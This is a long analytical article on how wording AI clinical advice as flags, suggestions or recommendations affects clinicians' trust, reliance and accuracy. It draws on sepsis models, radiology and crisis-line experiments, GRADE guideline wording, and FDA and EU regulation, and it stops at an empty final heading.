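# Suggestions or recommendations: how the framing and explanation of AI advice affect clinicians' trust

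## How advice, trust and reliance are defined and measured

Clinical decision-support tools are computer programs that give doctors and nurses information about a particular patient to help them reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment. Some apply rules written by experts, such as one that triggers a warning when two drugs interact. Others use statistical models trained on the records of earlier patients. The clinician normally makes the final decision, so the benefit to the patient depends on the quality of the tool's advice and on what the clinician does with it.

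Advice is any output that a designer intends to inform a clinician's decision, from a number on a screen to an instruction. Framing is the wording and layout of that output. Designers may also add an explanation, which is information about why the model produced the output. Researchers have studied explanations far more than framing. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who worked with AI advice. Of these, 19 examined explanations and two examined the style of communication, and only one of those two compared instructions with purely descriptive advice.

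### One patient, four displays

Designers of AI advice have a lot of freedom when the condition is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure), and use diuretics to remove excess fluid. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a case study of sepsis treatment, guidelines leave considerable uncertainty about how to give all three, and each has risks and benefits.

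Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a model that estimates a patient's risk of death in hospital under twelve treatment plans, each a combination of a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose. It bases these estimates on the most similar patients in past records. As an invented example, suppose a patient's blood pressure has stayed low after a first round of fluid. The model estimates the risk of death at 31% if treatment continues unchanged, 24% with a little more fluid and a higher vasopressor dose, and 25% with the higher dose alone. A designer could build any of the following displays from these estimates.

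| Display | What the doctor reads | Kind of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Estimated risk of death in hospital: 31% | Descriptive flag |
| Flag | High risk of death in hospital | Descriptive flag |
| List of options | Consider a little more fluid with more vasopressor (24%), or more vasopressor alone (25%) | Suggestion |
| Recommendation | Give a little more fluid and raise the vasopressor dose | Recommendation |

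A descriptive flag reports a feature or risk of the patient without naming an action. A suggestion offers something to consider and leaves the choice open, while a recommendation names one action or diagnosis as the one to choose. The model's estimates are the same in every row, but each display omits a different part of them. The recommendation does not show that another plan came within one percentage point of the recommended one. The risk score gives a precise number but omits the comparison between treatments, which a doctor at the bedside may need most.

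The flag also depends on a threshold that somebody has to set. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied a widely used commercial model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The four American health systems in the study, each using a locally tuned version of the model, needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37 to catch 60% of sepsis cases. A score of 30 would have triggered an alert in only two of the four.

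Any of these displays can include an explanation. For the treatment model, an obvious choice is a summary of the similar past patients and their outcomes.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Trust is a clinician's attitude towards a tool. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, use Lee and See's definition from work on automation, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is how far the clinician's decisions follow the tool's advice. A doctor can distrust a tool and still follow it because a busy ward leaves no time to check. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also describe people rating a system highly because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

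Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on advice without checking it adequately. Discrimination is the rate at which a clinician follows correct advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice, so it is zero for a clinician who always accepts or always rejects advice. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is, both overall and in the case at hand.

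Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Of the 140 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-report. Clinicians' answers depend on which patients they are asked about. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, found that 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. A single trust score would hide this difference. Trust also changes as clinicians see a tool succeed and fail.

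Questionnaire answers predict behaviour only weakly. When Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge pictures of skin lesions, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports a test of a newer questionnaire on 146 people whose first triage decision differed from the AI's. Its trust scores correlated with reliance at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for an older trust survey, but still left almost nine tenths of the variation in reliance unexplained.

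Reliance is hard to measure because a doctor can agree with advice without being influenced by it. If the doctor's first opinion already matches the tool's, researchers cannot infer reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes that people can form their own prediction before they consult the AI, which gives researchers a baseline.

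The dermatology experiment shows how much agreement with advice can exceed its influence. The dermatologists gave an answer, saw advice that was right in 79% of cases, and could then revise their answer. When the advice was right, their final answers were right 70% of the time, but this agreement overstates their reliance on the advice. In the 1,384 judgements where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer only 139 times, or 10%. The study counted undecided answers as wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas accepting all the advice would have raised it to 79%.

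### What following advice does to accuracy

For a decision with two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, simple arithmetic connects reliance to results. Let q be the probability that the advice is right. Let a be the rate at which the clinician follows right advice, and b the rate at which the clinician follows wrong advice. A clinician can end up with the right answer by following right advice, which happens with probability qa, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens with probability (1 − q)(1 − b). Adding the two gives

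accuracy = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b).

Suppose a tool gives right advice for 80 of 100 patients (q = 0.8), and a clinician follows 90% of the right advice (a = 0.9) and 60% of the wrong advice (b = 0.6). The clinician follows right advice for 72 patients and rejects wrong advice for 8, which makes 80 right decisions. This accuracy of 0.80 is the same as the tool's alone, because the clinician corrects 8 of the tool's errors but also rejects 8 pieces of right advice.

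Suppose the designer replaces the recommendation with softer wording, and clinicians become more sceptical of all the advice, so both rates fall by 0.2. Over-reliance drops from 0.6 to 0.4, which might look like a success in a safety report. But accuracy is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68, because for every 100 patients the clinician catches 4 more of the AI's errors but also rejects 16 more pieces of correct advice.

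If a softer framing lowers the rates of following right and wrong advice by the same amount d, accuracy changes by −qd + (1 − q)d, or (1 − 2q)d, where q is the share of advice that is right. Accuracy therefore improves only when q is below 0.5, meaning the tool is wrong more often than right. With a better tool, a softer framing must raise discrimination to improve accuracy, and a small rise is not enough. At q = 0.8, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so the rate of following wrong advice must fall by more than four times as much as the rate of following right advice.

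| Framing (q = 0.8) | a | b | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Softer, both rates 0.2 lower | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Softer, slightly selective | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Softer, strongly selective | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The same reasoning applies to designs that make advice more persuasive. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 lay people to judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with explanations for all of them. The first group followed right advice 67.8% of the time and wrong advice 56.2% of the time, compared with 77.4% and 64.6% in the second group. Accuracy was higher in the second group, at 66.9% against 61.8%,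 but discrimination, the gap between following right and wrong advice, was almost the same, at 13 and 12 percentage points. The extra information mostly made people agree more, which raises accuracy when the tool is better than its users. Agreeing more cannot make them more accurate than the tool, because someone who follows all its advice has exactly the tool's accuracy, q.

A single figure for how often people follow advice is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong advice, but 33.3% if they reject only right advice.

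The formula assumes that a doctor who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. This is true when the choice is between benign and malignant, but not when the doctor is choosing among twelve sepsis plans. If doctors who reject a wrong plan find the right one only half the time, an equal drop in acceptance of right and wrong advice helps only when q, the share of advice that is right, is below one third instead of one half.

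The formula also gives both kinds of error the same weight. At the thresholds that Wong and colleagues examined, only 13% to 26% of hospital encounters with an alert involved sepsis. For those alerts q is far below 0.5, so a framing that made doctors more sceptical of all of them would increase the number of right decisions. But if missing a case of sepsis does ten times the harm of a needless work-up, the break-even value of q drops to about 0.09, and the same framing would do harm at all four health systems. The weight of ten is only an illustration, but some such weight is needed to judge whether a softer alert is safer.

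### Vignette experiments and odds ratios

Most of the evidence on framing and explanation comes from vignette experiments, in which clinicians make decisions about written or simulated cases instead of real patients. Researchers prepare versions of a case that differ in only one feature, such as the wording of the advice. They randomly assign clinicians to these versions, so they can attribute differences in decisions to that feature. In *Development of GROVE*, a guideline for reporting such studies, Hillen, Visser and colleagues (2025) point out that manipulating real care is often impractical or unethical. Giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice about a real patient is a clear example.

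Vignette experiments are less realistic than clinical practice. Their outcomes are by definition proxies for real ones, as Hillen and colleagues put it. The clinical information in a written case has already been selected and tidied, and most of the evidence that vignettes measure clinicians' performance well comes from low-risk conditions, according to the methods guide *Surveys in clinical research*. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and only five measured all three of attitudes, actions and performance. A study needs at least these three measures to show whether trust, reliance and results change together.

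Experimenters also set q when they decide how many cases get wrong advice, so the overall accuracy in such a study depends partly on that choice. The rates a and b are easier to apply elsewhere because a hospital can combine them with the q of its own tool, though clinicians may well behave differently once they notice how often a tool errs.

Many studies report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, warn that readers often mistake odds ratios for ratios of probabilities, which exaggerates effects when the event is common, as following advice usually is. In the worked example, the softer framing cut the rate of following right advice from 0.9 to 0.7. The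 odds fell from 9 to 2.33, an odds ratio of 0.26, but clinicians followed right advice only 22% less often.

Odds ratios can also mislead about discrimination. The rate of following wrong advice fell by the same 20 percentage points, from 0.6 to 0.4, which gives an odds ratio of 0.44. Someone who compared this with the 0.26 for right advice might conclude that the framing had mainly affected responses to right advice, even though discrimination had not changed. The percentages of right and wrong advice followed are more useful for judging a design.

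### Physicians who rated AI advice lower and followed it anyway

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether a change in attitude brings a change in behaviour. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant judged eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two, chosen at random for each participant. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both were described as performing on par with experts in the field.

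Participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The researchers combined these answers into one quality rating for the advice. Participants then accepted the proposed diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and gave their own. Both forms of acceptance counted as following the advice. Any rejection of an inaccurate diagnosis counted as correct, so the study fits the two-way formula, with q = 0.75.

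Radiologists rated advice about half a point higher (0.53) when the label led them to believe it came from a human. Among the other, less specialised physicians, the difference was 0.22 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Radiologists were also better at detecting bad advice. They rated it a full point lower than accurate advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower.

The labelled source of the advice had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy for radiologists (p = 0.18) or the other physicians (p = 0.08). However, radiologists performed 40.1% better with accurate than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 37.5% better.

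The results for individual physicians show that expertise made more difference than those two similar figures suggest. Among radiologists, 27.5% followed both pieces of wrong advice and 28.3% rejected both. Among the less specialised physicians, 41.7% followed both and 17.3% rejected both. Everyone else followed exactly one, so radiologists followed wrong advice at a rate of about 0.50 and the less specialised physicians at about 0.62. If the reported accuracy gaps are percentage points, the rates for right advice were roughly 0.90 and 0.75. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was then about 0.4 for radiologists and 0.13 for the less specialised physicians, who followed more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice. Their overall accuracy was about 0.66, compared with about 0.80 for radiologists and the 0.75 they would have scored by always agreeing.

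Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who followed all the wrong advice as "susceptible". Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, which is weak evidence of a lasting trait. If every radiologist had followed wrong advice at random half the time, a quarter would have followed it in both cases by chance.

The separation of trust from reliance is better supported, but the evidence has limits. The researchers acknowledge that a half-point difference in ratings may be too small to change a diagnosis, or that radiologists may have expressed a scepticism about AI that they did not hold. The rating also mixes trust in the source with agreement about the findings. Because no group worked without advice, the experiment cannot show how many of the wrong diagnoses the advice caused. The researchers suggest anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, as one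 explanation for the errors, but some participants might have missed the same findings without advice.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, 10 with right recommendations and 11 with wrong ones. Before learning which recommendations were wrong, participants rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. They still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16.5% of the right ones, though the second figure includes some cases with no recorded answer. Their discrimination was about 0.34 and their accuracy 0.66. Because 48% of the recommendations were right (q = 0.48), general scepticism would hardly have helped, since lowering both acceptance rates by 0.2 would have raised accuracy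 by one percentage point.

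## What "suggest" and "recommend" mean in medicine and law

Developers who want to soften AI advice can replace "recommend" with "suggest". Clinicians already know both verbs from clinical guidelines, in which panels of experts advise how to treat a condition. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for judging evidence and wording advice. Under GRADE, clinicians are meant to respond differently to "suggest" than to "recommend".

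### The two verbs in clinical guidelines

*GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) defines the strength of a recommendation as the panel's confidence that a treatment's desirable effects outweigh its undesirable ones. A highly confident panel makes a strong recommendation, and a less confident panel makes a weak or conditional one. Some organisations word strong recommendations as "we recommend" and weak ones as "we suggest". *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a later guide to the system, keeps this division.

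The difference is easiest to see in what well-informed patients would choose. Almost every woman planning a pregnancy would take folate, which is cheap, has no proven adverse effects and prevents severe birth defects. That justifies a strong recommendation. Most women with early breast cancer would accept chemotherapy after surgery, but an appreciable number would decide that a small gain in survival is not worth the side effects, so Andrews and colleagues use it as an example of a weak recommendation.

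| | "We recommend" (strong) | "We suggest" (conditional) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed patients | All or almost all would choose the treatment | Most would, but a substantial number would not |
| Clinicians | Can spend less time on the decision and more on overcoming obstacles to treatment | Should spend more time finding out what the patient values |
| Policy makers | Can usually adopt it as policy and use it to measure quality of care | Need wide debate first, and should not judge quality by how many patients get the treatment |

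Both verbs name a single preferred action. Unlike a neutral list of options, "we suggest" expresses the panel's preference, though the panel expects some patients to decide otherwise. In the invented sepsis case, where the model estimated the risk of death at 24% under one plan and 25% under another, a clinician trained on GRADE would find "suggest" appropriate. A developer might choose the same verb because the model is uncertain, or to make clear that the doctor decides. If the tool prints "suggest" above every output, the clinician cannot tell from the word which decisions are close.

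Guidelines are not consistent either. NICE writes guidelines for the health service in England, and its style advice, *Writing recommendations*, uses "offer" for strong evidence and "consider" for less certain evidence. *Wording of American Urological Association Guideline Recommendations Does Not Signal the Strength* examined 754 recommendations in 18 documents. "Should" was the most common modal verb, at 73.9%, and the wording did not indicate how strong a recommendation was.

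### How strongly the wording binds clinicians

Andrews and colleagues cite a survey in which 445 people registered for a 2008 American conference on health-services research rated 12 terms on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 100 (full obligation). "Must" had a median of 100 with little spread, while "may" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. All the other terms, including "should", fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges. The survey is weak evidence about clinicians because only 30% of respondents provided health care. Respondents also rated how much obligation they thought the guideline writers intended, which may differ from how obligated they would feel.

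Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, asked 1,081 physicians in German-speaking countries what they would do after strong and weak recommendations. After a strong recommendation for a treatment, 85.8% would treat all eligible patients. After a weak one, only 8.8% would, while 44.4% would treat selected patients and 46.8% would only consider treatment. On average, physicians said they would treat 87.5 of 100 eligible patients after the strong recommendation and 45 after the weak one. Answers for the weak one varied widely, with most between 30 and 80.

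*"Might" or "suggest"?* (2012) randomly assigned 341 medical residents in Canada and the United States to one of three pairs of phrases: "we recommend" and "we suggest", "clinicians should" and "clinicians might", or "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend". Each resident read one strong and one weak recommendation and chose a hypothetical course of action. Most responded to the strong recommendation with an action that suited a weak one. No pair was clearly better than the others at conveying how strong a recommendation was.

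Differences in study design probably explain much of the disagreement. Griebenow and colleagues stated the strength of each recommendation, gave no clinical details, and showed everyone all four types (strong and weak, for and against) in the same order. The contrast was therefore obvious, and physicians had little else to base an answer on, whereas the residents had to infer the strength from a verb. Clinicians may therefore respond strongly to a grade they recognise and much less to the phrase meant to convey it. Andrews and colleagues advise panels to print a symbol beside the words and make an explanation of the grades easy to find, which an AI display could also do.

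Clinicians seem to want recommendations as well as evidence. In *Do clinicians want recommendations*, 86% of participants preferred to have a recommendation alongside the evidence summary when the recommendation was strong, and 81% when it was weak. Fewer than half interpreted the evidence summaries correctly. Adding a recommendation led to more appropriate intended actions in two scenarios, both with strong recommendations. A tool that shows only the evidence so that clinicians can decide for themselves may therefore leave many of them misunderstanding it.

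### Changing only the verb in AI advice

No experiment appears to have changed only the verb in AI advice and measured what clinicians then decided. The only study in Jackson and colleagues' review that compared instructions with descriptions changed much more than the verb. The guideline trial is the closest substitute, but its advice came from human panels, and it did not test how residents respond to wrong advice.

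Some papers on AI tools treat the effect of tone as settled. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) states that assertive or conservative framing directly influences how often clinicians override advice. Its results come from 480,000 simulated decisions by "synthetic psychologists", which the researchers programmed with tendencies to accept or reject advice. Such a simulation is useful for testing an interface before a trial, but it cannot show how real psychologists react to the choice of verb.

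Wording advice according to the tool's confidence can help clinicians discriminate between right and wrong advice but make them less accurate overall. Suppose a tool gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right. It words its 50 most confident outputs as recommendations, of which 48 are right, and the other 50 as suggestions, of which 32 are right. Clinicians follow 90% of the recommendations and 50% of the suggestions, but can't tell right from wrong within either group. Discrimination, the difference between how often they follow right and wrong advice, is 20 percentage points, compared with zero if they had followed 90% of everything. But accuracy is 68%, compared with 74%, because most suggestions are right and clinicians reject half of them.

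If the word "suggest" instead made clinicians check the case, so that they followed 85% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, accuracy would rise to about 80%. Like any softer framing, a graded verb improves accuracy only if it makes clinicians more selective about which advice they follow. The surveys measured only how much wording changes their overall willingness to act.

### The American test for unregulated software

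Developers also choose a form of advice for legal reasons. In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to seek clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

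1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

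The first condition makes framing irrelevant for many tools. Software that analyzes chest X-rays, like the model Gaube and colleagues described to their participants, is a device whether it recommends a diagnosis or only highlights a shadow.

For the fourth condition, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises developers to state the intended user and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also list relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing test result. In one FDA example, software lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker discloses that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but does not adequately disclose which inputs it uses or which variables most influenced the result. The software therefore fails the condition, even though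 it offers a list and the decision is not urgent.

Independent review in this sense depends on what the professional can examine, so a tool could satisfy the condition with clear documentation that busy doctors never open. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but this demands much less than measuring how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice.

FDA does exclude one situation in which review is unlikely. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition because the professional will probably lack time to examine its basis. FDA gives a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. However gently the developer worded them, all four displays of the sepsis model described earlier would probably fail for this reason if doctors used them for urgent treatment.

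### One output or a list

The form of advice has mattered most for the third condition. FDA (2022) interpreted "recommendations" to include a list of options, even a prioritized one, but to exclude a specific output or directive. It cited automation bias, arguing that a user who sees one answer is "more likely to accept a single output as correct" without weighing other information. In their presentation of that guidance, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) listed a treatment plan for a specific patient and a time-critical alarm among the outputs that fail this condition.

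Developers who wanted to avoid device regulation thus had a strong reason to display several options, whether or not the options improved clinicians' decisions. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics often objected that the rule forced developers to add artificial options to their tools when clinical guidelines recommended a single best one.

FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. FDA still holds that a specific output fails the third condition. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. The table compares the two versions of the guidance for software that meets the other conditions.

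| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of treatment options | Not a device | Not a device |
| One option, when others are also appropriate | Device | Device |
| One option, when no other is clinically appropriate | Device | Fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

The 2026 text also drops the claim that a single output makes automation bias more likely than a list does. The remaining discussion of automation bias now falls under the fourth condition and emphasises lack of time. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that FDA likewise removed urgency from the third condition but still considers it under the fourth. The revision therefore puts more weight on whether the clinician can check the advice and less on how many options the screen shows.

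The change still leaves developers with some uncertainty. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA did not define how a developer should judge whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, adds that FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion from a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary. A list of options that meets all four conditions is still legally safer than a single recommendation because it falls outside the definition of a device.

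The FDA's examples do not make clear what "clinically appropriate" means. One is software that proposes a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, which fits the phrase well. Another is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based partly on the patient's preferences. Under GRADE, a decision that depends on preferences is usually one where reasonable patients would choose differently from one another, so it is hard to see how only one plan could be appropriate.

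The examples also group together forms of advice that clinicians may treat very differently. FDA includes a prediction of future cardiovascular risk among its single recommendations, although this is a descriptive flag that doesn't specify an action. The word "recommendation" in the statute also covers lists that leave the choice open. Replacing "recommend" with "suggest" on the screen does not change a product's legal category. FDA defines automation bias as over-reliance on "a suggestion from an automated system".

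One phrase in FDA's examples could mislead clinicians if a developer copied it into the display. FDA describes software that recommends a specific antibiotic "for an HCP [health care professional] to consider", meaning that the professional makes the decision. If the software displayed "Consider this antibiotic", the wording would also imply to a British doctor used to NICE guidelines that the evidence is less certain.

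### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, and must be able to disregard or override that output. These requirements apply to many medical AI tools, because the Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess.

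The FDA used automation bias to decide which software could be exempt from device regulation, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the law already regulates to be designed so that users can stay aware of the bias. The article specifically mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so a developer cannot avoid this duty by replacing a recommendation with a risk score. But awareness is a modest standard, because a warning that the AI can make mistakes might make a doctor aware of automation bias without making the doctor any better at spotting a wrong answer.

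### Whether a suggestion shifts responsibility

Softer wording such as "suggest" may also appeal to clinicians and developers who worry about blame, because it seems to leave doctors more freedom. *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society (ECAS)* (2025) argues that guideline recommendations have become almost like commands. Practitioners feel bound by them however weak the data, and legal disputes tend to depend on them. If AI recommendations acquired the same status, a doctor who rejected one would have to justify the decision. Trauma clinicians have already raised this worry.

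Experiments on liability have varied what the AI advised and what the doctor did, but not whether the AI "suggested" or "recommended" it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI tool advised standard or non-standard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Physicians faced less blame for accepting advice to provide standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to provide non-standard care gave no similar protection.

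In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked lay people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it and 56% when the radiologist had used no AI. Unlike real jurors, the participants had not heard a full trial.

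In that case the AI had only reported an abnormality and had not told the radiologist what to do. The report still increased blame once it turned out to be right, so it is doubtful that the word "suggestion" would protect a doctor in the same position. Doctors also cannot know in advance which advice will prove right, so fear of blame for rejecting it may encourage them to follow right and wrong advice alike, whichever verb the tool uses.

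The choice of verb probably changes little for developers as well. Software that qualifies for the American exclusion must already let professionals rely on their own judgement, whether it "recommends" or "suggests". If doctors have no time to review the advice, or cannot see what it is based on, calling it a suggestion gives them a responsibility that the design makes hard to exercise.

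## Naming an action or describing the risk

Besides softening the verb in a recommendation, designers can leave out the action and only describe the patient. Two experiments with clinicians tested versions of this choice, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, a biased model influenced clinicians less when it flagged a risk than when it recommended an action. In the second, clinicians clearly improved on their unaided decisions only when the display included a recommendation.

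### Biased advice on a crisis line

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

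One group had no AI advice. The other four received advice from either an unbiased or a biased language model, as either a recommendation or a descriptive flag. The recommendation read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The researchers created the bias by training GPT-2, an early language model, on about 2,000 short sentences. It then advised calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. Participants did not know that a model might be biased.

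The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios. The second column compares the odds of calling the police when the model advised it with the odds when it did not. The last two columns show disparities between callers, where 1 means equal treatment. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Clinicians' group | Following advice to call the police | African-American compared with white callers | Muslim callers compared with those of unstated religion |
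|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

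Clinicians followed recommendations from the biased model about as strongly as those from the unbiased one, and their decisions became unequal. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians called the police for 30 of every 100 white callers, they would call them for about 40 of every 100 African-American callers in the same situation. Clinicians who saw flags followed the unbiased model less strongly and showed no sign of following the biased one. Clinical experience gave little protection against biased recommendations, which produced similar disparities among non-experts (odds ratios of 1.55 for race and 1.72 for religion).

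Hammaad Adam, the lead author, told Nadis (2022) in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves. Adam also cautioned that changing the framing would limit the harm from a biased model but not necessarily eliminate it.

### Other explanations for the weaker effect of flags

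The two displays differed in frequency as well as wording. Participants who received recommendations saw an instruction on every call, either to contact the police or to send medical help. Those in the flag groups saw a message only when the model detected a risk of violence. When the model favoured medical help, they saw no flag, and the absence of a flag is easy to overlook and does little to discourage contacting the police.

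That difference alone could explain why clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags less than its recommendations. Suppose an instruction to call the police multiplies the odds of doing so by 1.655, and an instruction to send medical help divides them by the same number. The odds ratio between the two is then 1.655 × 1.655, or 2.74, the figure for unbiased recommendations. If a flag were exactly as persuasive as the instruction to call the police, and the absence of a flag had no effect, the odds ratio would be 1.655, compared with the observed value of 1.57.

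The same reasoning does not explain the response to biased flags. It predicts an odds ratio of about 1.68, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is 1.33. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it advised calling the police more often than the unbiased one. But clinicians who received recommendations from the same biased model followed them, so this explanation works only if people find it easier to dismiss a flag than a recommendation.

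The evidence that flags kept decisions equal is weaker for race than for religion. The racial disparity under biased flags (1.12) was not significant but may still be real, and its interval (0.76 to 1.65) includes 1.54, the disparity under biased recommendations. Dividing 1.54 by 1.12 gives a ratio of 1.38, with an approximate interval of 0.8 to 2.4, so the data do not establish that flags reduced the racial disparity among clinicians. For religion, the same ratio is 1.89, with an interval of about 1.1 to 3.3, which does indicate a reduction.

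The finding that participants were unbiased without AI calls for similar caution. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly, and the researchers acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out more bias.

Equal treatment can also result from ignoring the tool. Non-experts hardly responded to flags from either model (odds ratios of 1.18 and 0.99), so neither model could make their decisions worse or better. Clinicians may have been more selective. They followed the unbiased model's flags more than the biased model's, but the evidence for this difference is borderline (the ratio between the two effects is 1.80, with an interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.3).

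Even if clinicians were selective in this way, that would not mean they could tell right advice from wrong, because a biased model can be right about an individual caller. The researchers measured disparities and did not score each decision as right or wrong, so their results cannot show whether flags made decisions more accurate.

The task was also only partly clinical. Adam and colleagues compare it to deciding whether to restrain a violent patient or call armed hospital guards. The instructions linked violence to the police, so a flag for violence implied calling them, whereas a flag for a high risk of death from sepsis would leave the choice of treatment open.

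### Recommendations for trauma teams

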